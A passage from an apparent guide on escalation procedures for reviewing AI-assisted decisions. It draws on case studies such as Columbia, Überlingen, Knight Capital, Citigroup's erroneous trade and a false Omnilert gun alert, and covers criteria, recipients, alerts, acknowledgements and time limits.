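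The pattern of disagreement matters as well as the score. In the table, the reviewers escalate the same number of letters but choose different ones, so they probably disagree about what the criterion means, and better definitions would help. Suppose instead that A escalates 30 letters and B escalates 10, all of which are among A's 30. They still agree on 80 letters, and kappa is about 0.41, but they seem to be worried by the same things, with B applying a higher threshold. In that case, the insurer needs to show both reviewers what threshold to use.

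Agreement between reviewers doesn't show that the threshold is in the right place. Two reviewers who follow the $10,000 rule will agree perfectly, and both will send the homeowner's refusal. To test the threshold, the specialist also has to decide all 100 letters, including those neither reviewer escalated. The specialist should do this without knowing what happened afterwards, to avoid the hindsight that makes the OpenAI case hard to judge.

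A variation of the test can show whether the criterion leaves the burden of proof unclear. The insurer picks letters whose files are missing a document. It asks one group of reviewers to escalate unless they can show that the letter is right, and a second group to escalate only if they can show that it is wrong. A third group gets the ordinary criterion. If some reviewers in the third group follow the first approach and others follow the second, the criterion needs another sentence to say which one applies.

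### Writing a better criterion

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canada's AI minister said companies should escalate credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way", according to Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). A reviewer couldn't use this wording to decide a case without definitions of "credible", "timely" and "responsible".

The insurer could replace "escalate significant disputes about cover" with something a reviewer can check. A reviewer would escalate any letter that refuses part of a claim if:

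- the policy has an add-on;
- the refused amount is more than $1,000;
- a document that affects the decision is missing from the file; or
- the reviewer can't point to the policy wording that supports the refusal.

The last two conditions place the burden of proof on refusals, which need support before they go out. A missing document is a reason to ask the specialist.

Observable triggers make it practical to report many cases. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. OpenAI's referrals to the police over possible violence averaged just over two a day in the following quarter. The difference has several causes, including an American law that requires companies to report apparent child abuse material. Another is that reviewers can often tell by looking at a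 file whether it qualifies, whereas a violent post requires them to predict what someone will do.

Reviewers may wrongly treat the listed triggers as the only reasons to escalate. A target, a means and a time are easy to look for, but a dangerous user may not mention them, which is why OpenAI changed its criteria. Any one trigger should be enough to escalate, but reviewers should also be able to escalate when none is present. The insurer's list needs another line that lets them escalate for an unanticipated reason if they write it down.

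Borderline examples help reviewers with decisions that the triggers leave to judgement. The best source is the 20 letters that the two reviewers disagreed about. The specialist decides each one and gives the reason in a sentence, and the insurer adds the most useful ones to the guidance. Pairs of similar letters with different answers work well. For example, the reviewer may send a letter that refuses to pay for a floor because of a slow leak the customer reported two years ago, but must escalate a similar letter if the only evidence of an old leak is a contractor's guess. The insurer should then repeat the test with new letters, because reviewers who have seen the answers to the old ones will agree about them.

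Many organisations add "if unsure, escalate". This makes escalation the default unless there is good reason to send the letter, which is sensible when the specialist is available and a wrong letter is expensive. If the rule raises escalations from 20 to 30 in every 100 flagged letters, the ten extra cases cost $100 a day at the earlier estimate of $10 each, and they also add delay to the queue. Ignoring that delay, the rule is worthwhile if it stops more than one $1,000 mistake every ten working days.

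Escalating when unsure would be a poor rule for calling the police, because the user would bear the consequences of the reviewer's doubt. OpenAI could reasonably tell its reviewers to consult an expert whenever they are unsure, and still require the expert to have positive evidence of a threat, though not necessarily a plan, before making a referral.

"If unsure" also fails to catch a reviewer who is confident but wrong. For example, a reviewer might check the homeowner's letter against the standard policy and find the exclusion there. The line about add-ons and the line about refusals of more than $1,000 would each still send that letter to the specialist.

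## Who receives an escalation and what they may decide

Escalating the homeowner's letter will help only if it reaches someone who can deal with it. Organisations often don't specify who that is. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 122 studies on accountability for language models and finds that writers call for human oversight without stating who should review the output, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule it.

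### What the recipient needs

The procedure should name a role that is always staffed. If it names one specialist, letters pile up when that person is ill. If it names "the claims team", everyone on the team may assume that a colleague has answered. Naming "the duty claims specialist", with a rota and a deputy, avoids both problems.

The recipient also needs the power to hold the letter while they consider it, and to stop it if they find a fault. A recipient who can only advise leaves the decision with whoever wanted to send the letter. The power can have limits. The Material Review Board, for example, could scrap a defective part but not accept one.

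The person who receives an escalation must have the expertise to judge the question it raises. The team leader in the first example was qualified to judge only whether the homeowner's letter was clear and polite, and approved it on that basis.

Finally, the person who receives an escalation should not gain from releasing the item under review. If a specialist's bonus depends on how many letters go out on time, holding one costs the specialist money. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, covers most of these requirements in *Human review*, which calls for reviewers with the knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge an AI's decisions. The ICO also says that reviewers should be able to influence senior managers and that their job descriptions should include their reporting lines.

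Expertise and independence can be hard to combine, because the people who know a system best often work for the department that wants to use it. The insurer can keep its specialist in the claims department but have someone outside the department set the specialist's pay and targets.

### Three requests to photograph Columbia

About 81 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a large piece of foam broke off its fuel tank and hit its left wing. Engineers saw the strike on the launch film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. The American military had telescopes and satellites that might have been able to photograph the wing in orbit, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests to use them.

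| Day of flight | Who asked | Whom they asked | What the recipient did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Bob Page, who chaired the group reviewing the film | Wayne Hale, a shuttle programme manager at Kennedy Space Center | Called a military representative on day 7 |
| 6 | Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration | Called a military support office, but described this as gathering information |
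| 6 | Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the team assessing the damage | Paul Shack, a manager in the engineering directorate | Told Rocha on day 7 that the shuttle's managers were not asking for images |

None of the requests began with the usual channel. During a mission, a request was supposed to go from the engineers' support room to the Mission Management Team, and then to a flight dynamics officer who dealt with the military. Rocha's team went through the engineering directorate instead, largely because managers from the usual channel took no part in its work. Under NASA's procedures, the team should have become a "Tiger Team", with defined responsibilities and programme managers in charge. Nobody gave it that status, so the team had a deadline for its results but no responsible manager.

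After Hale's call on the morning of day 7, the military began looking for suitable equipment. Austin told Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team. Ham asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for images. They said they hadn't requested any and didn't know of an official request. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it, and Ham told people that nobody had a requirement.

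She had asked the managers who would have known about a request made through the usual channel, but the engineers had used other channels. She never asked the team analysing the damage, and later said publicly that she hadn't known its members wanted images. The board criticised managers for asking who wanted the images instead of whether they were worth having.

The engineers then tried to supply the missing requirement. A contractor's manager had told the team's other co-chair that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need". When the board later asked team members what that meant, most of them shrugged. The team needed photographs to estimate the damage reliably, but had to show that the damage was serious to justify requesting them. As with Challenger, the burden of proof was on the people who were worried.

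The team also wrongly believed that managers had considered and rejected its request, when the cancellation was partly a response to Hale's request. Rocha wrote an email calling the decision "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" but didn't send it, because he didn't want to jump the chain of command. The next day a colleague in mission operations offered to pursue the request through her own department. Rocha declined because he believed the same programme managers would still have to support it.

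Ham had the authority to get the images but lacked other things a recipient needs. She was due to help manage the next launch, which NASA might have had to delay if foam proved to be a safety problem. The board found that most of her questions about the foam concerned that launch. No one in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military's equipment could do, but managers assumed that the pictures would be poor.

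Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. Photographs might not have saved them. According to notes the board obtained, Ham said NASA couldn't do anything about any damage it saw. The board later concluded that a rescue by another shuttle, Atlantis, would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had discovered the damage early enough. NASA didn't seriously examine its options during the flight because its managers didn't think the damage was dangerous.

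Two rules would have helped. Anyone who receives a misdirected request should pass it to the right person, and anyone who refuses a request should tell the people who made it why. If the homeowner's letter goes to the legal department by mistake, the lawyers should forward it to the claims specialist rather than report that nobody has asked them a legal question.

### The ladder and the direct line

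Many organisations escalate cases in stages. The reviewer asks a supervisor, who may ask a specialist, who may ask a senior board. This saves the specialist time. In the queue described earlier, 12 cases an hour were too many for one specialist, but if a supervisor settles half of them first, the mean time to a decision is ten minutes.

The disadvantage is that serious cases can fail to reach the top. If three people in turn each recognise and pass on 80% of the serious cases they see, only 51% get through (0.8³). Details can also be lost as each person summarises the case for the next. On day 9 of Columbia's flight, engineers presented their analysis of the foam strike and stressed how uncertain it was. An hour later, the manager they had briefed gave the Mission Management Team a spoken summary without their charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but the discussion quickly moved to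 whether the damage would mean extra maintenance after landing, and the official minutes didn't mention the foam.

The alternative is to send the question straight to whoever knows most about it. In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), the organisational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe call this *deference to expertise*. High-reliability organisations practise it when they set rank aside in an emergency. For Weick and Sutcliffe, the expert may not be the most experienced person, since long experience doesn't guarantee knowledge of the problem at hand.

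The loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows why an escalation should reach someone with expertise in the specific problem. The managers consulted Calvin Schomburg, an engineer they trusted, who told them that the foam strike was a maintenance problem and that they didn't need images. Schomburg was an expert on the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. But the first analyses indicated that the foam may have hit the front edge of the wing, which was made of reinforced carbon panels, and he was not an expert on those. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that neither he nor the managers distinguished clearly between the tiles and the panels. The managers had skipped the intermediate levels of escalation and gone directly to the wrong expert, and because he agreed with them, they didn't look for another.

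The insurer can reduce this risk by listing recipients by subject instead of leaving reviewers to choose. Questions about cover go to the claims specialist, those about prescribed wording to the legal department, and all others to the team leader. The list should also state what each recipient is not qualified to decide, which nobody did for Schomburg.

The specialist can judge better than the chief executive whether the add-on covers the homeowner's floor, because that is a question of fact and interpretation. But some decisions still belong with senior managers. A senior manager should have to decide whether to keep using an AI that gets 14 such letters wrong a day, because that means deciding how much risk the insurer should accept and who should bear it. The specialist can inform this decision by estimating the error rate.

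### When a second checker makes the first less careful

Having a second person check a recipient's decision can make it safer, but the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that added checks can also backfire. His article on guarding nuclear sites, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), describes three ways extra guards can make a site less secure: one of them may be a thief, each guard may pay less attention because the others are there, and managers who feel better protected may take more risks.

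The second problem is the most relevant to escalation. Two independent specialists who each miss 10% of bad letters would together miss only 1%. If having a colleague makes each of them miss 20%, they would together miss 4%, which is still better than one specialist working alone. Two specialists would be worse than one only if each missed more than about 32%.

That assumes the second specialist really checks the letter. Suppose the second can see that the first has approved it, agrees without checking 80% of the time, and reads the other 20% of letters properly but misses 10% of the bad ones. If the first specialist, relying on this second check, now misses 15% of bad letters instead of 10%, then 12.3% get through, which is more than the 10% that got through when the insurer paid only one specialist.

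Something similar happened during Columbia's flight. Safety representatives attended the meetings of all the main groups, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, they went along with the analysis that the foam strike was harmless and did not question it. One safety contractor asked whether any safety staff had been involved in that analysis, and stopped inquiring after hearing that a colleague had been and agreed with it. When NASA's most senior safety official was asked about getting images, he deferred to the shuttle's managers.

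A second checker may still be useful, but Sagan's argument means that the insurer should have each specialist record a decision before seeing the other's, and occasionally include a letter with a known fault. If the second specialist approves that letter, the insurer knows that the second check isn't working.

### Two opposite orders over Überlingen

Late in the evening of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One was a Russian Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people to Barcelona, the other a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

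The controller was doing the work of at least two people. His colleague had gone to rest, an unofficial arrangement that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians were working on the equipment, so he had no visual collision alert and his main telephone line was off. The backup line was faulty, and he spent time trying to phone another airport about a delayed flight. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but couldn't reach him by phone, and the regulations didn't allow them to warn the crews directly.

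Both aircraft also carried a collision-warning system called TCAS. When two aircraft get too close, their TCAS computers coordinate instructions for one crew to climb and the other to descend. The German air accident bureau (BFU) reconstructed what happened next in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

At 21:34:49 UTC, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly. Seven seconds later, just as he finished speaking, TCAS issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's pilots obeyed. In the Tupolev, a copilot who had no official duties on that flight said, "It says 'climb'." The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his order, which ended the discussion, and the Tupolev kept descending.

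The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent 23 seconds after it began, but the controller was talking to the delayed flight and didn't hear them. The Tupolev's TCAS issued a command to climb faster, and the copilot again pointed this out. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet at 21:35:32, killing all 71 people on board.

The crew of the Tupolev had 36 seconds to choose between two authorities, and the rules they had to go by were contradictory:

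- The rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) allowed pilots to follow TCAS but didn't clearly require it. They left pilots free to use "their best judgement and full authority".
- ICAO did warn against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to a TCAS instruction, but it put this warning in a volume of mainly technical specifications.
- The Tupolev's manual described obeying air traffic control, along with keeping a lookout, as the most important way to avoid a collision. It called TCAS "an additional instrument". A different page prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS instruction.
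- Guidance from a group of European aviation authorities stated that pilots should follow TCAS if it conflicted with a controller. It had no legal force for either aircraft.

The conflict was foreseeable. When the aircraft collided, Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, was already preparing a bulletin about crews who responded badly to TCAS. The first case in Law (2002), in *ACAS Bulletin 1*, is an earlier incident in which a controller's instruction was the opposite of the one from TCAS.

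In November 2003, ICAO changed its procedures to require pilots to follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller tells them to do something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the TCAS instruction. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, on the pilot's website Code7700, notes that pilots trained in the United States had been putting TCAS first all along. ICAO already had a rule that once a pilot reports a TCAS manoeuvre, the controller should not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the conflict is over. That rule couldn't help at Überlingen because the controller didn't hear the report.

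There are good reasons to put TCAS ahead of the controller. The controller's radar picture updated every 12 seconds and didn't show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. TCAS had more recent information and had already coordinated the two aircraft. But the coordination works only if both crews obey TCAS. The Boeing's pilots followed its instructions correctly and died because the other crew followed the controller's instead.

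The insurer's specialist and legal department could also give a reviewer opposite orders. The specialist might want a sentence about the exclusion removed while the legal department insists that every letter include it. Unlike pilots, the insurer can stop and hold the letter until the two agree. It needs a rule about whose order the reviewer follows only for cases where waiting would do harm, and it should write that rule before such a case arises.

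### Breaking a tie with a confident machine

The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, issued by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) in May 2026, calls for more than one person to independently oversee any decision that has legal effects or could seriously affect someone. The organisation should also have a formal way to settle disagreements between those people, or between a person and a highly confident AI system, with a documented tie-breaker and, where necessary, escalation to senior management.

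The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a test of legal compliance, and the EDPS leaves each institution to choose how to settle disagreements between a person and the AI. The simplest rules are to always follow the person or always follow the AI, but neither is very good.

Suppose the AI judges 95% of letters correctly and the reviewer judges 90% correctly, with independent mistakes. Out of 1,000 letters, they would disagree on 140. Letting the reviewer decide those would produce 95 mistakes, and letting the AI decide would produce 45. Sending all 140 to the specialist would cost $1,400 at the earlier estimate of $10 each. If just two of the AI's 45 mistakes would have sent out a bad letter, at $1,000 each, escalating would cost less than letting the AI decide.

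Disagreement between the reviewer and the AI is a good reason to escalate, even when the AI is usually right. Until the specialist answers, the insurer should take whichever course is easier to undo, which usually means holding the letter. The reviewer shouldn't have to rebut the AI's confidence score, because an AI that never received the add-on can report high confidence and still be wrong.

Escalation to senior management is a weaker solution if the disagreement is about facts, because a director who has never read the add-on will probably side with the more persuasive person or with the machine. The EDPS also recommends recording how often overseers agree, which would help an organisation notice when one of them is copying the other. It wants operators to be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, so that a junior employee who suspects a widespread fault can act without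 first persuading a director.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of this compulsory for *high-risk* systems, such as those employers use to choose staff or banks use to assess credit. The Act's high-risk list includes pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance but not home insurance claims, so it probably wouldn't cover the imaginary insurer's letters.

Article 14 requires companies to design each high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output and stay alert to automation bias. These people must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

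Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If one of the two disagrees, the match doesn't count. The rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and those are some of the most likely uses. The Act's preamble also allows one of the two to be the person operating the system. If the second person can see the first one's answer, Sagan's objection applies.

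Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them. If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. The Act sets separate deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

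These duties resemble the list of what a recipient needs, except that Article 26 doesn't require the overseer to be independent of whoever benefits from the decision. So a company could give the job to a sales manager with the right training and enough authority. Neither article specifies where an overseer should take a case they can't resolve.

The duties also don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, and Chaturvedi and colleagues' review still gives that date. But an amending law came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the date when the part of the Act containing both articles starts to apply to the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such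 as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028.

### Who can overrule a safety concern at an AI company

The largest AI companies publish frameworks for handling catastrophic risks from their models, such as help with making biological weapons. These documents describe who makes the decision if staff think a model is too dangerous to release. The companies revise them often, so the details below apply to the versions named.

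Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The board of directors can reverse that decision, and its safety committee can review decisions and demand reports. Employees who think the company is breaking the framework can raise concerns through an established procedure.

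OpenAI's framework is clearer than the arrangements for Columbia, since an employee can find out which body makes recommendations and who can overrule it. But OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members, can reject their advice, and benefits from a successful release. The board is the only independent check the framework describes, and the framework does not require the chief executive to wait for the board when the advisory group objects.

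Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in its May 2025 version (since revised), named a Responsible Scaling Officer to receive reports that the company was breaking the policy. Staff could report anonymously, and the policy promised them protection from retaliation. Reports about the officer could go to a member of the board of directors. The officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. If they decided to release the model, they first had to tell the board and a separate trust. The policy gave no rule for resolving disagreements between the two of them.

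The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* was vaguer. When a model reached a warning level, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would approve the company's response. The framework gave three councils as examples, joined by "and/or", so an engineer couldn't tell from the framework which one had the final decision.

None of these versions set a time limit for answering an employee's concern or required a release to wait while someone considered it. They also included little about what a worried employee could do after the final decision-maker said no, which was the situation Rocha was in on day 7. A California law that took effect in January 2026 fills part of the gap. It requires large AI developers to let certain employees report catastrophic dangers anonymously, to update them monthly on the investigation, and to share the reports with directors quarterly.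 The law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer who comes across a danger while doing other work may not qualify.

The frameworks also cover only the most extreme risks. The dispute over the ChatGPT account that OpenAI didn't report to the police, for example, is about one user rather than whether a model is safe to release. Disputes like this need a different procedure.

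## Alerts, acknowledgements and time limits

Even a recipient with the right expertise and authority has to receive an escalation message, understand the request, acknowledge it and make a decision. Everyone who saw the original alert then needs to hear the decision. People easily forget this last step because the problem seems to be over by then. For example, at a school in Maryland, police with guns confronted a teenager about 17 minutes after staff had decided that he wasn't a threat.

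### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

Schools in Baltimore County use Omnilert, AI software that searches security camera images for guns. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained safety staff look at each alert and either validate it and notify the police, or cancel it, after which nobody does anything more. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

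| Time on 20 October 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert flags Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School, and sends out an alert. |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The school system's director of school safety, a safety manager and a facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal, who hasn't noticed the cancellation, reports the alert to the school's police officer. Because it is after school hours, the officer calls the local precinct. |
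| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

Allen was holding a bag of chips. He described "like eight cop cars" and officers pointing their guns, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. His grandfather told The Banner that a month later Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where the police had found him.

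The AI made a mistake, and the reviewers corrected it within two minutes. The rest of the procedure should have been easy.

The Banner reported the findings of an investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education. The principal opened the alert as a text message, followed a link to the video, paused it and enlarged the image. Someone zooming in on the student's hand on a phone screen could miss the cancellation, which came in a separate text. The principal also tried to contact the safety staff but evidently didn't reach them, since they would have said the alert was cancelled. The principal noticed the cancellation only after the police reported that they had cleared the school grounds.

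It is hard to blame the principal much for this. Someone who thinks they see a student with a gun, and can't reach the people responsible for dealing with it, will probably call the police. The school system expected administrators to work with its safety office instead, but that rule works only if they have a phone number that somebody always answers.

Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. Each extra recipient raises the chance that someone will act on an alert after it has been cancelled. If each of 15 people has a 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.98^15, or 26%. With three recipients, it is 6%.

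The principal may also not have known how often the alerts were wrong. Omnilert had sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police. Administrators had reportedly received in-person training before the system went live, but the inspector general's office couldn't verify this because nobody provided attendance logs. There had been only a few meetings about the alerts and no individual training.

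The inspector general recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts, hold training twice a year, and have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The school system said it would adopt the recommendations. Moving to the app is probably the most useful, because a text message stays the same after someone cancels the alert, while an app can replace the image with the word "cancelled". Software could also phone anyone who has opened an alert but not its cancellation.

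### Knight Capital's 97 emails

At Kenwood, somebody acted on a message meant only for information. The opposite failure is sending a warning to a group in which nobody is responsible for reading it. Knight Capital, a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, lost more than $460 million this way on 1 August 2012. The American securities regulator, the SEC, explains how in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

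Knight had been installing new code on the eight servers of its order router, which sends customers' orders to the stock exchanges. A technician missed one server, which still had an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003, but some of the new orders would trigger it. The function no longer counted the shares it had traded, so it would keep sending orders after a customer's order was complete.

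Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails about an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. When trading began, the router made more than four million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders.

The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the loss by making the emails part of its monitoring. That is plausible, but employees would also have had to understand the emails. "Power Peg disabled" sounds like good news unless the reader knows that Power Peg was obsolete and that new orders should never have reached it. A more useful message would have explained that orders for the new programme were reaching retired code, and asked a named engineer to find out why before 9:30 or keep the router disconnected.

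Knight's staff also had trouble understanding what they saw after the market opened. Senior employees watched a huge position build up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen didn't display limits, so they had to know the figure already, and they couldn't quickly tell where the position was coming from. Knight had no procedure for an incident like this and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. During the search, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million for every minute the router ran.

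### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field and created a set of orders worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority lists the warnings that followed.

The trader first checked a field that should have displayed the total value. A data feed was down, so the software multiplied 58 million by a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. At 8:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible. Reading them all would have meant scrolling through 40 screens. The trader could click "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose to override without scrolling down.

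Some of the 711 alerts were *hard blocks*, which a trader can't override, and these stopped $248 billion of the orders. A final confirmation box showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

That last click suggests that clearer messages are not enough. The final box was short and its figure was correct, but the trader had just dismissed hundreds of warnings and apparently treated it as another one.

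The orders then went to an algorithm that would sell the shares gradually through the day. Within six seconds, Citigroup's monitoring software produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Because of scheduled leave, the team that normally watched for these had handed over at 8:48 to a desk that usually monitored orders from outside clients. That desk didn't escalate the alerts or the hundreds of suspended orders that followed. As European share prices fell, its staff phoned other trading desks, checked the news to find out why, and answered clients' questions. They didn't learn that Citigroup was involved until a senior manager told them.

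The trader noticed the mistake at 9:07 while looking at a different risk system, and cancelled the orders at 9:10. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. A third team, which monitored for disorderly markets, emailed the second desk at 9:31. The team received no reply and followed up four hours later. If the trader had not noticed the mistake, the algorithm could have kept selling in the meantime.

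The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the regulator responsible for the soundness of British banks, added £33.9 million.

The automatic controls did much better than the alerts, which someone had to read. They blocked or suspended orders worth about $418 billion of the original $444 billion. The FCA found that one more hard block, on the total value of a set of orders, would have cancelled all the orders. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013, but the London desk only got one 11 days after the incident.

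An insurer can't replace its claims specialist with a hard block, because somebody has to interpret the add-on. But it can hold the letter automatically and then ask the specialist, so an unread message only delays the letter.

### Messages for action and messages for information

A message that needs a decision should go to one named role, and anyone else who needs to know should get a different message. For the homeowner's letter, the specialist's message might read:

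> The duty claims specialist needs to answer this question before 4:30 p.m. today. Does this customer's add-on cover a slow leak that began before they bought it? The draft letter, which is on hold, refuses $6,000 for the floor. The policy, the add-on and the plumber's report are attached. If you haven't answered by 4:30, the case will go to your deputy.

The alert starts with who must act and by when, because the specialist may see only those words on a phone. A question with a clear answer comes next. If the alert read "Please review the attached letter" instead, the specialist might only check the spelling.

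The team leader might get a message that begins "For information only" and explains that the specialist is handling the case. It would be better still to send the team leader nothing until the specialist has decided. Under that arrangement, Kenwood's principal would have been told only that safety staff had checked an alert and found no threat.

Delaying the message would be harder to defend if there were a gun, because a principal could use those two minutes to lock doors. A school might reasonably decide to warn the principal at once. In that case the message should include a note that staff are checking the image, a number to call, and instructions for what to do in the meantime.

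Labels also have to be accurate. Citigroup called its 284 alerts "information alerts", although the FCA expected the desk on duty to escalate them. That label is meant for messages that need no action, so people learn to ignore them, and an urgent alert with the same label will probably get no response.

Grouping related alerts reduces the number of messages people have to read. Citigroup's 284 alerts arrived at almost the same moment and had one cause, so one message could have covered them all: "One trader has just sent 284 oversized orders, worth $189 billion in total." At the imaginary insurer, if software flags 40 letters in an hour because they all ignore the same add-on, the specialist needs one message about the add-on with the 40 letters attached. But the software shouldn't group letters only because they failed the same check, or a serious case may end up far down a list of trivial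 ones.

### Read-back and other acknowledgements

The trader's click on "OK" was a weak acknowledgement, showing only that the box had appeared on the screen and that somebody had dismissed it. An automatic read receipt for an email shows even less, since people open messages by accident or when they have no time to read them.

Hospitals have a stronger method for *critical results*, laboratory results so abnormal that the patient may need immediate treatment. Suppose a laboratory phones a ward to report a potassium level of 6.8, high enough to disturb the heart's rhythm. The nurse writes down the patient's name and the result and reads both back, and the laboratory worker confirms them or corrects any mistake. Without this check, a nurse who misheard the result as "3.8", which is normal, might leave the patient untreated. The laboratory also records who took the call and when, so that staff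 can later find out where a message stopped.

*Read-back* works because the recipient has to repeat the information, which lets the sender compare it with the original. It takes a few seconds and catches mishearing, mixed-up patients and writing errors. It can't catch a mistake in the original result or show that the recipient knows what to do, because a nurse can repeat "6.8" perfectly without realising that it is dangerous. The laboratory worker can address this second problem by asking who will treat the patient.

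Pilots and air traffic controllers also use read-back. Before the mid-air collision over Überlingen, the controller didn't hear the Boeing's crew report their descent. His silence was the only sign that the message hadn't got through, and the crew had seconds to notice it.

The same idea could have helped Citigroup's trader. Before displaying the total value of the orders, the software could have asked the trader to type it. The trader would presumably have typed 58 million, and the software could have refused to continue because its own figure was $196 billion. It is harder to type a total without thinking than to click "OK". Traders would find it tiresome to do this for every order, but Citigroup could have required it only for orders above a certain size.

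At the insurer, the specialist might acknowledge the message by writing, "I'm deciding whether the add-on covers the floor. You'll have an answer by three." If the specialist replies that the letter reads well, the reviewer knows immediately that the specialist has misunderstood the question. The specialist must write the reply personally, because an acknowledgement drafted by email software wouldn't show whether they had understood.

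### Passing the case to a deputy

If the recipient doesn't acknowledge a message, the software should pass it to someone else without waiting for the sender to notice. Citigroup's third team took four hours to follow up its email, and it is easy for senders to delay like this when their own part of the job seems finished.

The insurer can work out the time limits backwards from the mailing deadline. If the letter has to leave with the six o'clock mail, and correcting and rechecking it takes half an hour, the insurer needs a decision by 5:30. If the deputy needs an hour, the case must reach the deputy by 4:30, so a specialist who receives it at two o'clock has two and a half hours. If the reviewer escalates at five o'clock, neither the specialist nor the deputy has enough time, and the letter should wait until the next day.

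The limit for acknowledging a message can be much shorter than the limit for deciding. The specialist can take two hours to study the add-on, but needs only a minute to confirm that they have the case. If they haven't confirmed within 30 minutes, the software can alert the deputy early. It shouldn't count time in the queue as a failure to respond, or on busy afternoons the deputy will receive many cases that the specialist was about to open.

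A deputy is less help if the same event, such as a training day for the whole department, keeps both the specialist and the deputy away. If 5% of cases arrive when neither is available, at least 5% will get no answer, however conscientious the two are at other times.

A deputy also has to be able to do the work. At Citigroup, there was a "general understanding" that the second desk would take over when the first wasn't staffed, but the second desk didn't ordinarily monitor suspended orders from Citigroup's own traders. It took over on a public holiday, six minutes before the mistake. At a handover, the new person should confirm that they are now responsible and state what they are watching for, which is another form of read-back.

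### When time runs out: hold or release

If neither the specialist nor the deputy answers, the item gets the default outcome. If the organisation hasn't chosen a default, the outcome is usually whatever its software does.

The comparison is between the harm of waiting and the harm of a mistake. As before, *p* is the probability that the item is bad and *M* the cost of releasing a bad one. Let *h* be the cost of each hour's delay and *T* the number of hours until somebody can decide. Holding is cheaper when:

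*hT* < *pM*

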